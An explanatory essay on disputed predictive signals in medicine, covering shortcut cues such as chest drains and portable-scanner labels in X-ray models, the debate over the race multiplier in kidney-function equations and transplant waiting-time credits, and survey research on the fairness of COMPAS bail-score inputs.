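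Kina and Petersen (2026) explain in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* that better image models do not solve the problem, because training does not discourage a model from using a visible drain that correlates with the diagnosis. They trained a standard model on films in which drains and collapsed lungs usually occurred together. Its AUC was 0.995 on test films that followed this pattern and 0.23 on films that broke it. A score so far below 0.5 means the model was mostly ranking films by the drain.

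The signal can be another disease instead of a device. *RoentMod* (2025) describes a program that adds a chosen disease to a normal X-ray. In every diagnostic model the researchers tested, adding one disease changed the predictions for all the others. For example, adding fluid in the lungs changed the predicted chance of a hernia.

### The portable scanner: artefact or sign of illness

Patients who can stand usually have their X-ray taken from back to front. Those too ill to stand have it taken from front to back, often with a portable scanner at the bedside. According to *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* (2022), a little over a third of the NIH films are front-to-back, and these often have "AP" (anteroposterior) or "portable" visibly written on them.

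Suppose a pneumonia model relies on the word "portable". One radiologist calls it an artefact that has nothing to do with the lungs. Another replies that it shows the patient was too ill to move, which is exactly what a doctor would want to know. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) recommends writing such beliefs down as a causal diagram, with an arrow from each cause to its effect. The first radiologist's diagram has two branches:

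- Department → portable scanner → word on the film
- Department → chance that the patient has pneumonia

Some departments use portable scanners and also happen to treat more pneumonia. The word and the disease go together because they share a cause, and the link will change if the hospital moves its scanners or its patients. The second radiologist draws a single chain:

- Pneumonia → severe illness → portable scanner → word on the film

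Here the word is an indirect result of the disease, like a fever chart. Both radiologists expect it to predict pneumonia, though neither thinks the scanner causes the disease, so a high AUC on the hospital's own films cannot show which of them is right.

A better test is to compare portable and ordinary films within one department. If the first diagram is complete, the word should no longer predict pneumonia there. If it still does, the second radiologist has a stronger but not conclusive case. Heart failure or a major operation can also keep a patient in bed, so the word might indicate serious illness in general.

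The Mount Sinai data suggest that both radiologists are partly right. Pneumonia appeared on 41.1% of portable films from the wards and 32.8% of those from the emergency department. The published counts imply a rate of only about 17% for the hospital's other films, most of which were not portable. Pneumonia was therefore more common on portable films, but its rate also varied by department. Zech and colleagues' model distinguished the two departments' portable films every time. They later discovered that the emergency department's scanners came from a different manufacturer and that its films were stored with black and white reversed. Nobody would defend these differences as signs of illness, and they would disappear when the hospital bought new machines.

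Data can also show whether the link holds at another hospital. At a hypothetical hospital, 10% of patients have pneumonia, and staff use the portable scanner for 60% of those patients and 20% of the rest. A patient with a portable film therefore has a 25% chance of pneumonia (0.06 out of 0.24), compared with 10% for patients overall. At a second hospital with the same rate of pneumonia, staff use portable scanners for everyone. The word "portable" carries no information there, but a model from the first hospital would still assign every patient a 25% risk. *No Fair Lunch* (2023) warns against relying on spurious correlations for this reason.

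Even a link that holds everywhere may be unhelpful, depending on what the model is for. Suppose an emergency department uses it to decide which unread films a radiologist should see first, before anyone is treated. If the model counts the word "portable" as evidence of disease, patients X-rayed at the bedside move up the queue, and someone who walked in with early pneumonia moves down. The doctor who ordered the portable film already knows the patient is very ill, and may count that fact twice when combining the model's score with their own impression. Zech and colleagues accept that a model of this kind might work well at other hospitals and still have little clinical value.

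The second radiologist has a better case when the model reviews films after treatment, for example to estimate how many of a hospital's patients had pneumonia last year. No one's care then depends on the answer for a single film, and the word could make the estimate more accurate as long as staff used the scanners consistently.

Chest drains show the same contrast more sharply. A drain does not help find collapsed lungs that nobody has treated yet, but it is good evidence when counting past cases. In Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues' *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026), a clinician asked an AI coding agent to build a detector that relied less on drains. The detector's measured dependence on drains fell from 0.53 to 0.07, and its AUC on drain-free films from a hospital in Nagoya rose from 0.701 to 0.898. In its guidance, the agent recommends using the detector before anyone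 inserts a drain and warns that the detector finds only 55% of collapsed lungs in patients who already have one.

Data can therefore show whether the word predicts pneumonia within a department, whether it does so elsewhere, and how many walk-in patients the model misses because of it. People still have to decide what the model is for and how many missed walk-in patients to accept in exchange for finding bedside patients sooner.

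Developers sometimes decide which signals count as evidence before anyone looks at an X-ray. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) includes instructions for an AI auditor that checks which features a collapsed-lung detector has learned. The instructions list "portable/supine" as a spurious cue, along with drains, pacemakers and image borders. This is reasonable for a study of shortcuts, but it makes the first radiologist's answer a rule, and the auditor's results won't show that the second radiologist objected.

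### A penalty for using the wrong reasons

Once someone has decided that part of an image is irrelevant, a developer can train the model to ignore it. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, do this with a loss function that has three terms:

L = Σₙ Σₖ −yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d (Aₙ_d · ∂/∂xₙ_d Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

The first term is the cross-entropy used for the Gleason labels, where yₙₖ is the label and ŷₙₖ is the model's probability for answer k on image n.

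The second term is the penalty on wrong reasons. xₙ_d is the brightness of pixel d in image n, and Aₙ_d is 1 if an expert has marked that pixel as irrelevant and 0 if not. The derivative measures how fast the sum of the model's log probabilities changes as the pixel gets brighter. If that rate is 3 at a marked pixel, the pixel adds 9λ₁ to the loss. An unmarked pixel adds nothing, however much the model relies on it.

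The third term penalizes large values of the model's weights, θᵢ, which is a common safeguard against fitting the training data too closely. λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two penalties.

Developers usually choose settings such as λ₁ by checking accuracy on films held back from training. That fails here because the held-back films contain the same shortcut, so using it raises the model's accuracy. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms are about equal in size. If λ₁ is much higher than that, the model stops learning the task and does no better than guessing.

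They tested the method on images of handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. The shade of the square indicated the digit in training but was random in the test. An ordinary model classified 55% of the test digits correctly, compared with 96% for the same kind of model on digits without squares. When the squares were marked as irrelevant, the penalty restored accuracy to that level.

The formula takes one mask, A, per image, so a developer with two radiologists has to combine their outlines. Radiologists normally outline the evidence, whereas A marks everything outside it. Taking the union of the outlines therefore penalises the smallest area, and taking the intersection penalises the largest. A weighted mask could set A at each pixel to the share of radiologists who left that pixel out of their outlines. The table shows how much of the full penalty applies under each rule.

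| Pixel | Union of outlines | Intersection of outlines | Weighted mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both radiologists outlined it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only one outlined it | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Neither outlined it | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Setting A to 0.5 applies a quarter of the penalty, not half, because the formula squares A. To apply half the penalty, a developer would have to set A to about 0.71. Ross and colleagues used only zeros and ones in their masks and suggested weighted masks as future work.

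If only the second radiologist outlines the word "portable", the model can use it freely under the union but is penalised in full for using it under the intersection. The intersection would also penalise using a faint patch of pneumonia that only one radiologist noticed, and if the two outlines do not overlap at all, it would penalise using any part of the image. Under the weighted mask, the model can keep using a disputed signal if it improves the answers enough to outweigh the penalty. That is sensible when the radiologists are unsure where a shadow ends. But the word "portable" may improve the answers because it is a shortcut, so the model could still rely on it heavily if the penalty is weak.

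*MSE-Nets* (2023) trains a separate network for each annotator, tracks the pixels on which the annotators agree, and averages the networks' predictions at the end instead of merging the masks at the start.

### How far radiologists agree on where the evidence is

Radiologists must agree that a finding is present before they can agree on its outline. In *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, radiologists checked 1,100 chest X-rays for six findings. Agreement between individual readers, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.51 for enlarged hearts and fractures, 0.37 for collapsed lungs and 0.18 for nodules. When readers disagreed about a fracture, it was usually because someone had missed a subtle break, which a second look can correct. They disagreed about fluid in the lungs because they set different thresholds for calling it abnormal, and resolving that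 requires an agreed definition.

In *Inter- and Intra-Observer Agreement When Using a Diagnostic Labeling Scheme*, six radiologists labelled 100 X-rays and agreed more on broad, descriptive labels than on labels that required them to interpret what they saw. A developer who asks radiologists to outline "increased density" will probably get more consistent masks than one who asks them to outline "pneumonia".

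Some studies define agreement on regions so loosely that it means little. *Evaluation of the Performance of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Algorithm* had three radiologists draw boxes around findings, counted two boxes as agreeing if they shared even one pixel, and averaged the boxes to get the reference region. If two equal square boxes share only a corner pixel, about half of their average covers tissue that neither radiologist marked. Using that average as a mask would permit the model to rely on this tissue and penalise it for using most of the area each radiologist marked.

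Developers often score heat maps against CheXlocalize, a public collection of chest X-rays on which radiologists have outlined the findings. *MedicalPatchNet* does so by checking whether the map's peak falls inside the outline and how much the two areas overlap. Both scores depend on the outline being correct, although another radiologist might have drawn it differently.

Radiologists disagree much less about a coarse mask. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) defines a region around the lungs and heart. In three datasets, on average 96% to 99% of the area that radiologists had marked fell inside it. Penalizing a model for using anything outside this region would discourage it from relying on a word in the corner of the image, and would rarely penalize it for using real evidence. It would not discourage the model from using the part of a drain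 that lies inside the chest.

### When the shortcut lies inside the mask

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, tested the penalty from Ross and colleagues on the kind of signal the two radiologists disagree about. In their training set, 90% of the pneumonia films came from one view, either front-to-back or back-to-front, and the test set reversed the pattern. An ordinary model had an AUC of 0.20, compared with 0.76 when the view was unrelated to the disease. With the penalty, the AUC was still only 0.21, even though radiologists had drawn boxes around the pneumonia.

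This is probably because the view changes the appearance of the whole chest, including the lungs inside the boxes. Erasing the word "portable" would leave most of that signal in the image. Viviano and colleagues did better with a method that trains a model to respond the same way when they scramble everything outside the box. Its AUC was 0.68, but its heat maps matched the boxes no better than before. Another method produced the best-matching maps but had an AUC of 0.49, which is no better than guessing. The datasets were small and the reversal was extreme, but the results show that a heat map in the right place is poor evidence that a model will work elsewhere.

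In *Learning from the Right Regions*, Faruqui and Dubey (2026) penalised models for the share of a heat map's strongest areas that fell outside radiologists' boxes, counting an area as inside if any box covered it. In one model, the share of the whole map inside the boxes rose from 14% to 63%, and three others showed similar gains. Diagnostic performance changed much less, with average precision rising in three models and falling very slightly in the fourth. All the test films came from the same collection as the training films, so the study cannot show whether the models would do better at a new hospital.

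Kina and Petersen do without masks and correct the model's scores separately for films with and without drains. If a fraction π of one group has the disease in the training data, their formula converts a score r to what it would be if the fraction were π*:

r′ = (π*/π)r / [(π*/π)r + ((1 − π*)/(1 − π))(1 − r)]

Suppose 75% of films with drains and 25% of films without them show a collapsed lung, and the correction adjusts both rates to a π* of 50%. A score of 0.9 with a drain and a score of 0.5 without one both become 0.75, because the drain no longer affects the score. In the experiment, a correction based on this idea raised the AUC from 0.23 to 0.73 on films that broke the usual pattern. The model had evidently learned real signs of disease, but the drain had outweighed them in its scores. On films that followed the pattern, the AUC fell from 0.995 to 0.73. The correction also requires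 knowing whether each new film shows a drain. It is useful for disputed signals because a hospital could apply it for triage and leave it off when counting past cases, without retraining the model.

### Race as a signal nobody can see

*Reading Race* (2021) reported that models can predict a patient's self-reported race from X-rays and other scans, which human experts cannot do. The models did this across hospitals and types of scan, so they were probably not just recognising local equipment. The researchers found no part of the image that consistently explained the predictions. They also found that models trained for other tasks, such as detecting disease, learn features that predict race.

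Unlike the kidney equations, these models do not take race as a declared input. Those who want to remove the signal fear that a model will use it anyway. *FUTURE-AI* (2021), a set of recommendations for medical imaging, warns that race could become a shortcut and lead to unequal decisions about treatment where race is medically irrelevant. Testing a model at another hospital would not remove this worry, because the signal seems to carry over from one hospital to another.

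Removing information about race is difficult, however, because there is no region for a radiologist to mask. A developer would have to train the model until its internal features no longer revealed race. Kina and Petersen note that this training discards everything that goes with the unwanted signal, which can make a model worse at its main task. If a disease is more common in one group, some of its real signs may disappear along with the signs of race. A model may also contain information about race without using it in a diagnosis.

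A fair test would compare how often the model misses disease in each group before and after removing the signal. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that groups may appear to differ simply because they have different diseases, so it tests every group on the same mix of findings. If a gap remained on such a test, and removal narrowed it without causing more missed disease overall, there would be a good case for removal. Removal would not help patients in the worse-served group if it narrowed the gap only by missing more disease in the better-served group.

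## Kidney function: whether an equation may use race

The equations that American laboratories used to estimate kidney function included race explicitly, as a multiplier for Black patients, whereas models that read chest X-rays can detect a patient's race without being given it. Anyone could see the multiplier and work out its effect, but kidney specialists still disagreed about whether the equations should include it.

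### What the equations estimate

The glomerular filtration rate (GFR) is the volume of blood plasma, in millilitres, that the kidneys filter per minute, scaled to a standard body size. Doctors can measure GFR by infusing a marker substance and tracking how fast the body clears it, but *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation* (Mohottige, Olabisi and Boulware, 2023) describes this as laborious, costly and often impractical. Laboratories usually estimate GFR from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that the kidneys remove. A high level in the blood suggests that the kidneys are filtering poorly, but it can also mean that the patient has a lot of muscle, eats a lot of protein or takes a drug that slows the removal of creatinine.

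Doctors act on the estimate at fixed thresholds. *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment* (Williams, 2023) summarises international guidelines that recommend treating chronic kidney disease when the estimate is below 60, referring the patient to a specialist below 30 and listing them for a transplant at 20 or below.

The multiplier dates from 1999. Researchers had measured GFR in 1,628 patients during a trial of low-protein diets and looked for variables that would help predict it. At the same creatinine level, age and sex, Black patients had a higher measured GFR than white patients, so the new equation multiplied Black patients' results by 1.21. A 2009 equation from the Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration (CKD-EPI), based on ten pooled studies, reduced the multiplier to 1.159. Delgado, Baweja and colleagues write in *Reassessing the Inclusion of Race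 in Diagnosing Kidney Diseases* that specialists saw the 1999 adjustment as an advance because the studies behind it included Black patients, a group at high risk. An earlier equation, from 1976, had relied on data from 249 white men.

For a man with more than 0.9 milligrams of creatinine per decilitre of blood, the 2009 equation is

GFR = 141 × (creatinine / 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.159 (if Black)

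The equation gives a 60-year-old man with a creatinine level of 3.48 a result of 18.0 if he is white and 18.0 × 1.159 = 20.9 if he is Black. Only the white man can join the transplant list, which requires a result of 20 or lower. The Black man's result reaches 20 only when the figure before multiplication has fallen to 20 / 1.159, or 17.3. If that figure falls by two units a year, he can join the list about 16 months later than a white man with the same blood tests.

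The delay alone does not show that the multiplier is wrong. Black participants in the 2009 data had a measured GFR 15.9% higher, on average, than other participants with the same creatinine, age and sex, so the man's true GFR may well be closer to 20.9 than to 18.

### The case for removing race

Critics of the multiplier argue that race is a social category, that it is a poor stand-in for muscle mass, and that using it delayed care for Black patients.

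Mohottige and colleagues use the history of the data to support the claim about social categories. In the 1999 study, staff assigned patients to a race by skin colour and counted 87 Hispanic patients, 17 Asian patients and 23 others as white. Later studies pooled Black participants from the United States and France, though "Black" may not describe the same people in both countries. The multiplier also made estimates worse in several African countries and among Black Europeans, which is hard to explain if being Black itself raises creatinine.

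Williams replies that a variable does not have to be biological to improve a prediction. Age is also an imperfect guide to the state of a person's body, yet nobody proposes removing it. He also says race is recorded consistently enough to use. In the American transplant registry, the provider's entry matched the patient's own description for 98.6% of Black patients. He attributes the multiplier's failures in Africa to body build, since Black adults in Ghana and South Africa have about 47 kg of fat-free mass, compared with 59 kg in the United States. This is a reasonable defence of using the multiplier for Americans, but in making it Williams concedes that body build matters more than race.

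The evidence on muscle is mixed. The 1999 paper cited studies showing that Black people have more muscle on average, but Mohottige and colleagues criticise those studies for using convenience samples and unvalidated measurements. A later study estimated muscle mass from the body's electrical resistance and found that adjusting for muscle mass did not remove the racial difference in creatinine. Williams considers that method too inaccurate to settle the matter. He prefers a French study that measured muscle on CT scans and found that muscle explained nearly all of the difference, though he acknowledges its sample was modest. He also cites a national survey in which Black Americans had 11% more muscle than white Americans on average.

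Even if Williams is right about the average, the multiplier adds the same 15.9% to the results of a frail Black woman and a Black bodybuilder. Race is a proxy here for muscle mass, which laboratories do not measure. Delgado and colleagues found no method of measuring body composition that was ready for routine use with the equations, and adding height and weight did not improve the estimates. One San Francisco hospital tried to avoid the problem by labeling the results with and without the multiplier "high muscle mass" and "low muscle mass". Neil Powe, its chief of medicine, told Titus (2021) that this "stereotyped ethnic groups even more".

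The multiplier postponed the date at which some Black patients could join the transplant list. Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston dropped it in 2017, and Titus reports that nine patients gained an average of 476 days of waiting time as a result. It is less clear that the multiplier made anyone's disease worse. In a study covered by Healio's *Black patients coded non-Black in GFR estimation wait-listed earlier for kidney transplant* (2021), Black patients whose results were calculated without it joined the list earlier, but the time until they needed dialysis or a transplant did not change. Delgado and colleagues also point out that Black patients were more likely to see a specialist late even before laboratories routinely estimated GFR.

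Williams objects that the old equation gave Black and non-Black patients the same treatment at the same level of kidney function, which is a sensible definition of equal care. Critics answer that Black Americans develop kidney failure at about three times the rate of white Americans, so an overestimate is especially harmful to them. Both positions are compatible with the same measurements.

### The case for keeping race

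Manski, Mullahy and Venkataramani (2023), in *Using Measures of Race to Make Clinical Predictions*, argue that any variable that changes the probability of illness should inform treatment, and that patients of all races are better off when it does. Suppose a treatment does more good than harm only for patients whose risk exceeds 10%. Among patients with identical test results, the risk is 12% in one group and 6% in another group of the same size. A doctor who ignores the group would use the average risk of 9% and treat nobody, so the first group would miss a treatment that would help. If the risks were 16% and 6%, the average would be 11%, and the doctor would treat the second group needlessly. A doctor who took the group into account would treat only the first group in both cases.

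The argument assumes that doctors use the prediction only to choose the best treatment, and that using race has no other drawback. Critics dispute both assumptions, since they think a racial term in a formula encourages doctors to believe that Black bodies are different. The argument fits some uses of GFR better than others. A more accurate estimate helps a doctor choose a drug dose without affecting other patients. But donor kidneys are scarce, so when a new estimate moves one patient up the waiting list, another moves down. Better predictions may still improve how kidneys are allocated, but they cannot give every group more kidneys.

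Williams makes a different argument, that removing race shifts error from one group to another. There are two ways to remove it. A laboratory can drop the multiplier and leave the rest of the equation alone, or statisticians can refit the equation, which means recalculating all its numbers from data without a race variable. The refitted CKD-EPI equation of 2021, for a man with more than 0.9 milligrams of creatinine, is

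GFR = 142 × (creatinine / 0.9)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age

The two 60-year-olds with a creatinine level of 3.48 now both have an estimate of 19.3, so the Black man can join the list. But the estimate for a white man of the same age with a level of 3.2 rises from 20.0 to 21.3, so he has to wait.

Titus reports how the equations performed in 4,050 people with a measured GFR, 14.3% of whom were Black. The table gives each equation's median error and the share of people it placed in the correct stage of kidney disease.

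| Equation | Patients | Median error | Correct stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, with multiplier | Black | 3.7 too high | 63% |
| 2009, with multiplier | Non-Black | 0.5 too high | 69% |
| 2009, multiplier dropped | Black | 7.1 too low | 59% |
| 2009, multiplier dropped | Non-Black | 0.5 too high | 69% |
| 2021, refitted | Black | 3.6 too low | 62% |
| 2021, refitted | Non-Black | 3.9 too high | 67% |

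With the refitted equation, the share of estimates within 30% of the measured value rose from 85% to 87% for Black patients and fell from 89% to 86% for everyone else. These changes are small, and the test included only about 580 Black people, so their figures might be slightly different in another sample. All three equations put roughly a third or more of patients in the wrong stage.

The direction of the errors matters more to the dispute. The old equation overestimated GFR in both Black patients and others, by amounts that differed by 3.2 units. The refitted equation underestimates it in Black patients and overestimates it in others, leaving a gap of 7.5 units. Dropping the multiplier without refitting would leave a gap of 7.6. Refitting therefore hardly reduces the gap, but it divides the error almost equally between the groups. Lesley Inker, who led the refitting, told Titus that the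 new equation's main advantage is that it does not disproportionately affect any one group. In Williams's view, it makes Black patients easier to diagnose by making everyone else harder to diagnose.

Williams cites a projection that 5.51 million non-Black adults would lose their diagnosis of kidney disease and another 4.59 million would move to a milder stage, while 434,000 Black adults would gain a diagnosis and 584,000 would move to a more severe stage. The non-Black figures are larger partly because there are many more non-Black adults. Powe warned that the simulations behind such projections do not account for how doctors and patients behave. Williams would prefer separate equations for Black and non-Black patients, which he expects to have the least bias for both. That would answer his complaint about accuracy, but it would give race a larger role in the calculation than it had before.

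### When accuracy makes little difference to patients

Adding race to a model can improve its predictions without helping patients much. In *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, Coots, Linn and colleagues show this for diabetes screening, using a method from earlier work by Coots, Saghafian, Kent and Goel. They trained two models on data from about 18,000 adults. Both used age and body mass index, but only one used race and ethnicity. The model without race was clearly less accurate, underestimating risk for Asian patients and overestimating it for white patients. Even so, 94% of people received the same recommendation from both models, and using race increased the total benefit of screening by only 0.2%.

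The gain was small because race mostly changed recommendations for people near the threshold. Guidelines set that threshold where the benefits of a blood test roughly equal its costs, so patients near it have little to gain or lose. Coots and colleagues leave open whether the gain is worth the risk of stigma. Supporters of using race could argue that a 0.2% gain across a whole population is worth having, while critics could argue that it is too small to justify any stigma.

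The result does not transfer easily to the transplant list. A patient at 20.9 and a patient at 19.3 may be equally ill, but only the second can start to build up waiting time, which affects priority for years. Coots and colleagues treat kidneys as a separate problem for this reason. They think the old equations were largely accurate for both groups and that underestimating Black patients' GFR could lead to overtreatment. They would rather policymakers who want more equal access to transplants pursue it openly than through a less accurate estimate. An open policy would be easier to judge, since nobody could mistake it for a correction of the measurement.

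### How the task force decided

In July 2020, the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology announced a joint task force on race in the diagnosis of kidney disease. Its 14 members included kidney specialists, a pharmacist, a laboratory chemist and two transplant recipients. The members began by telling one another which way they leaned. According to Titus, they held more than 40 sessions, heard 97 experts and took testimony from about 450 students, clinicians, patients and members of the public.

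The task force worked for ten months. It first drew up 30 statements that all members accepted, and labelled the claims in them as evidence or value. It then listed 26 ways to estimate GFR, with and without race, and narrowed them to five by consensus. In September 2021, it recommended that all American laboratories adopt the refitted creatinine equation immediately. It also called for wider use of cystatin C, another substance in the blood that reflects kidney function, especially to confirm results in people who have or may have kidney disease.

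*Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients*, a review for pharmacists, lists the six attributes the task force used to compare the approaches. Each attribute has a factual part and a part that requires a value judgment, though the task force did not divide them this way.

| Attribute | Factual question | Value judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Availability and standardisation of the test | How many laboratories can run it? | How long is it acceptable to wait for a better test? |
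| Implementation | What would the change cost? | Is a single national method worth that cost? |
| Diversity of the study population | Who took part? | How much diversity is enough? |
| Performance against measured GFR | How large are the errors, and in which direction? | Which errors are worse? |
| Consequences for care, tracking and research | Whose diagnosis or treatment would change? | How should one group's gain count against another's loss? |
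| Patient-centredness | What do patients want? | How much weight should their wishes have? |

The task force's labels did not always separate evidence from values. Delgado and colleagues tagged "Race and ethnicity are social and not biological constructs" as evidence, although much of the dispute is about what follows from that sentence. They tagged as a value a prediction that cystatin C tests could become cheaper. They also recorded as evidence that the existing equations were equally accurate for Black and non-Black patients, and as a value that an equation should not be less accurate for one race than another. Together, those two statements give no reason to remove race. The reason has to come from a judgment about using race at all, and the first advantage the task force named for the refitted equation was that it "does not include race in the calculation and reporting".

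The sponsors had already made that judgment. In *Removing Race from Estimates of Kidney Function* (National Kidney Foundation, March 2021), the leaders of both societies jointly said that race modifiers should not be in the equations. When the task force reported its recommendations six months later, the practical question was which race-free method to choose. Inker and Powe also belonged to both the task force and the group that developed the equation it recommended. Their expertise was hard to replace, but an outside reviewer could have defended the choice more easily.

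The task force members kept their deliberations confidential so that they could speak candidly. In Healio's *NKF-ASN task force completes race-eGFR project; ‘more work ahead’* (2021), Powe said that they had split over a couple of approaches but found a solution that "all of us embraced". They did not hold a unified vote on every issue. In their accounts of the process, the members do not identify the disputed approaches, name who objected or assign weights to the six attributes. A hospital that cares more about accuracy than speed therefore cannot redo the decision using its own priorities.

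Using creatinine and cystatin C together gives a more accurate estimate than creatinine alone, and the difference in accuracy between Black and non-Black patients is smaller. Yet Elaine Ku, quoted in UCSF's *For Black Patients, Nixing ‘Race Adjustment’ May Improve Kidney Transplant Odds* (2022), found that the refitted creatinine equation may do the most to reduce racial differences in waiting time before dialysis. A specialist who puts equal access ahead of accuracy might therefore choose creatinine alone. AJMC's *Dual-Biomarker Approach Best for Equitable Kidney Disease Risk Assessment, New Data Find* describes a later analysis that strengthens the case for using both markers, because it found that the creatinine equation without race may understate Black adults' risk of kidney failure and death. Cost and availability favoured creatinine when the task force reported. Medicare paid $5.12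 for a creatinine test and $18.52 for cystatin C in 2020, and only about 2% of laboratories ran cystatin C themselves.

### Giving back waiting time

A new equation could not help patients whom the old one had already kept off the transplant list, so the national transplant network decided to backdate their waiting time. Sources give different dates. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, an audit of one transplant center, gives July 2022, and Boston Medical Center's *New study finds early success in a nationwide intervention* gives December 2023. The most reliable dates are in *Waiting time adjustment approved for kidney transplant candidates affected by race-based calculation*, from UNOS, the network's contractor. The network banned equations that use race on July 27, 2022. Its board approved the correction on December 5, 2022, the policy took effect on January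 5, 2023, and hospitals had until January 3, 2024 to comply.

To qualify, a Black candidate needs an old laboratory result that was above 20 with the multiplier but would have been 20 or below if calculated without race, as with the man at 20.9. SRTR (2024), the national registry of transplant recipients, notes that hospitals may use any equation without race. They can therefore drop the multiplier, even though the task force had advised against that method for diagnosis.

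A study published in March 2026 examined the effect on 181,314 candidates, 31% of whom were Black. HCPLive's *How Rewriting Race-Based GFR Equations Changed Kidney Transplant Access* reports that 21,119 candidates were credited with extra waiting time, with a median of 1.7 years. The researchers compared the trend in transplants before and after the policy began. Among Black candidates, the rate rose by 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 7.0), then declined slowly, at the same pace as the rate for other candidates. By June 2025, 7,484 of the people who received credit had a new kidney, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026), though some would have received one anyway.

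The study found no significant change for other candidates. Ebony Boulware, a co-author of the review by Mohottige and colleagues, wrote in a commentary that the findings suggest the policy did not harm people of other races. The evidence for that is weaker than it sounds. If every additional transplant for a Black candidate had meant one fewer for a candidate of another race, the rate for others would have fallen by about 5.3 × 31/69, or 2.4 per 1,000 listings. The confidence interval for their change, −1.8 to 0.7, excludes a fall that large, but a smaller one is quite possible. (HCPLive gives the estimate as 0.6, but the interval suggests it should be −0.6.) Transplants also increased overall during the study, which could have hidden some displacement.

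The study found that Black candidates received more transplants after they were given more waiting time, as expected in a system that rewards waiting time. This is little evidence about whether the old equation was inaccurate, because the researchers did not compare the candidates' estimates with their measured GFR, and the same credit would have moved people up the list even if 20.9 had been exactly right. Someone who believes the multiplier was accurate can therefore accept all the study's results and still consider the credit a mistake. Others can support the credit as a remedy for unequal access even if the multiplier was accurate.

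The correction also missed some patients. CU Anschutz, the University of Colorado's medical campus, reports that 32% of Black candidates' listings received extra time in the first year. Some patients had no earlier results because doctors discovered their disease only when their kidneys failed, and others had lost the paperwork. At the single center, 274 patients were eligible for a correction, but 104 lacked the required laboratory records and only 109 received one. Because the correction depends on old blood tests, it helps patients who had little medical care the least, and they may have waited longest.

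Boulware urged similar efforts for other medical tests that use race. The US Department of Health and Human Services had already issued a rule in 2024 under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act. Starting on May 1, 2025, the rule required health providers receiving federal money to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use race and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. As issued, it did not ban race as an input, so a hospital could keep a tool that used race if it could defend how the tool used it.

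## Bail risk scores: whether people disagree about facts or values

The kidney task force discussed its claims as a group and then labelled them as evidence or value, but some of the labels were doubtful. Researchers studying bail have instead used surveys to find out whether people disagree about facts or values. In American courts, a judge decides whether a defendant goes home or stays in jail until trial, and some judges first see a risk score from a computer program. One program, COMPAS, uses the defendant's criminal record and answers to a long questionnaire about their life.

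Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, surveyed 576 people in the United States about ten inputs to COMPAS. The respondents were 196 experienced workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for paid online tasks, and 380 people from a survey panel that roughly matched the US population. Each input came with an example question, such as "How many of your friends have ever been arrested?" Respondents rated on a seven-point scale how fair it was to use each input in a bail decision. They also rated how far they agreed with eight statements about each one.

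| Property | Statement about the input |
|---|---|
| Reliability | Courts can assess it reliably |
| Relevance | It is relevant to this decision |
| Privacy | It is private |
| Choice | A person can change it by making a decision |
| Causing the outcome | It can cause the defendant to breach bail |
| Causing a vicious cycle | Using it can cause a vicious cycle |
| Causing disparity | Using it can harm groups that the law protects |
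| Caused by group membership | Belonging to such a group can cause it |

The team took these eight properties from law, philosophy and social science. In a pilot survey, people could explain their verdicts by ticking any of the properties or writing in another reason. They ticked relevance for 74% of verdicts, and fewer than 3% of respondents wrote in a reason.

### Which inputs people accept

The next table shows the verdicts of the 196 Mechanical Turk workers, leaving out neutral answers.

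| Input | Unfair | Fair | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current charges | 3% | 95% | 0.78 |
| Defendant's own criminal history | 3% | 94% | 0.75 |
| Substance abuse | 24% | 68% | 0.28 |
| Stability of work and housing | 29% | 62% | 0.20 |
| Personality | 44% | 46% | 0.14 |
| Attitudes to crime | 51% | 40% | 0.15 |
| Neighbourhood safety | 64% | 30% | 0.25 |
| Criminal history of family and friends | 67% | 26% | 0.27 |
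| Social life and free time | 70% | 23% | 0.29 |
| Education and behaviour at school | 71% | 21% | 0.29 |

A majority judged five of the ten inputs unfair. None of the five is race or sex, so the objections go beyond the usual concern with discrimination. The panel ranked the inputs similarly, but its members agreed less.

The consensus score is based on entropy, a measure of how evenly answers are spread. If p is the share of people who give each answer (unfair, neutral or fair), then

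consensus = 1 − (−Σ p ln p) / ln 3

The score is 1 if everyone gives the same answer and 0 if the three answers are equally common. For family and friends, the shares of the three answers are 0.67, 0.07 and 0.26, which gives a score of 0.27. The measure is strict, since the score is low even though about two-thirds of people gave the same answer.

Respondents also disagreed about the properties. Consensus was above 0.5 for at least some inputs on relevance, reliability and privacy. It was below 0.5 for every input on the other five properties, which the team groups as causal. It was lowest, under 0.2, on whether an input causes disparity and whether group membership causes the input.

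### The argument for a shared moral rule

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues then tested whether one rule could turn everyone's property ratings into their verdicts. They used logistic regression, which gives each property a weight and adds up the weighted ratings:

ln[p / (1 − p)] = b₀ + b₁r₁ + … + b₈r₈

Here p is the probability that a person calls the input fair, r₁ to r₈ are that person's ratings of the eight properties, and the weights b are the same for everyone. With neutral verdicts counted as fair, the rule predicted 88% of the Mechanical Turk workers' verdicts and 87% of the panel's.

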